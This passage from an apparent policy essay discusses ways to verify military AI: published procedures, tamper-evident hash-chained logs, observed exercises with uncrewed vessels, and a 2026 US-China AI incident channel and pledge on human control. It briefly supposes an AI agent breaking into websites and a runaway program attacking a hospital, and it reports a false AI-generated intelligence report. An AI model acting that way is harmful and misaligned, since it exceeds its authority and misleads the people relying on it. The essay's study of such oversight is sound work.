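Governments could start by publishing their procedures, as the United States does with Directive 3000.09. Other governments could then ask whether the right people approved a weapon, although publication would not prove that forces follow the procedures. A government could publish who may activate an automatic mode and how it reviews errors without revealing how the weapon finds targets.

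Logs could help after an incident by recording the time, sensor reading, settings and any human command whenever a system raised an alarm or fired. A standard mathematical function would turn each record into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. Changing even one digit in the record produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can work out the record from the fingerprint. Each record would also include the previous record's fingerprint, so nobody could alter an old entry without changing all the later ones.

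A government could give a rival or neutral state the latest digital fingerprint of its drone records every day. If one of its drones then sank a ship by mistake, the government could release the relevant records, and the other state could confirm that nobody had rewritten them since the fingerprint was shared. This would support a claim of malfunction, but it would not prove that the records were complete or that the sensor data was accurate. A government that had ordered the attack would refuse to release the records.

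Exercises give another kind of evidence. Under the Vienna Document, a European security agreement, states must notify one another of large exercises and invite observers to the biggest. Two navies could do something similar with uncrewed vessels to show that they stop at a boundary or hold fire when they lose their radio link. The host could load different software the next day, but its operators would have practised restraint, and observers would know what a vessel in safe mode looks like. Benjamin Zala recommends informal measures of this kind for AI in nuclear command, including regular dialogue, exchanges of information and unilateral moratoriums.

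### The American-Chinese channel

After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue that month, during trade talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but it is unclear whether that round took place.

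As of mid-November, neither the United States nor China had said publicly who would staff their planned AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites in either country. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents, and then would need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

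Bessent and He are economic officials who do not command troops. A channel between them could help after a runaway program attacked a hospital, but if a drone opened fire, military officers would need to speak to each other, and both sides would have to take the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

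Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He added that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself. Taken literally, this is the only American-Chinese commitment that covers the decision to start a conventional war. The promise Biden and Xi made in 2024 applied only to nuclear weapons.

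The evidence for the agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions. The International Court of Justice held in 1974, in a case about French promises to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, that a leader's public statement can bind a state. But the leader must intend the statement to be binding, and a minister's description of a private conversation is poor evidence of that intent.

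The promise would also be easy to keep, because a president who ordered a war based on a chatbot's report would still be "involved" in the decision.

Huxiu's commentary suggests that the false report about the cargo ship prompted the incident channel, because CNN published the story two days before the September talks. Neither government has connected the two, and the timing may be a coincidence. The channel might not have helped in that case. A government can warn its rival about an AI failure only once it knows of one, and the Americans thought they had good intelligence until the senior analyst reread the report. Asking China about the cargo would have revealed the operation, and the Americans would have had little reason to believe the answer.
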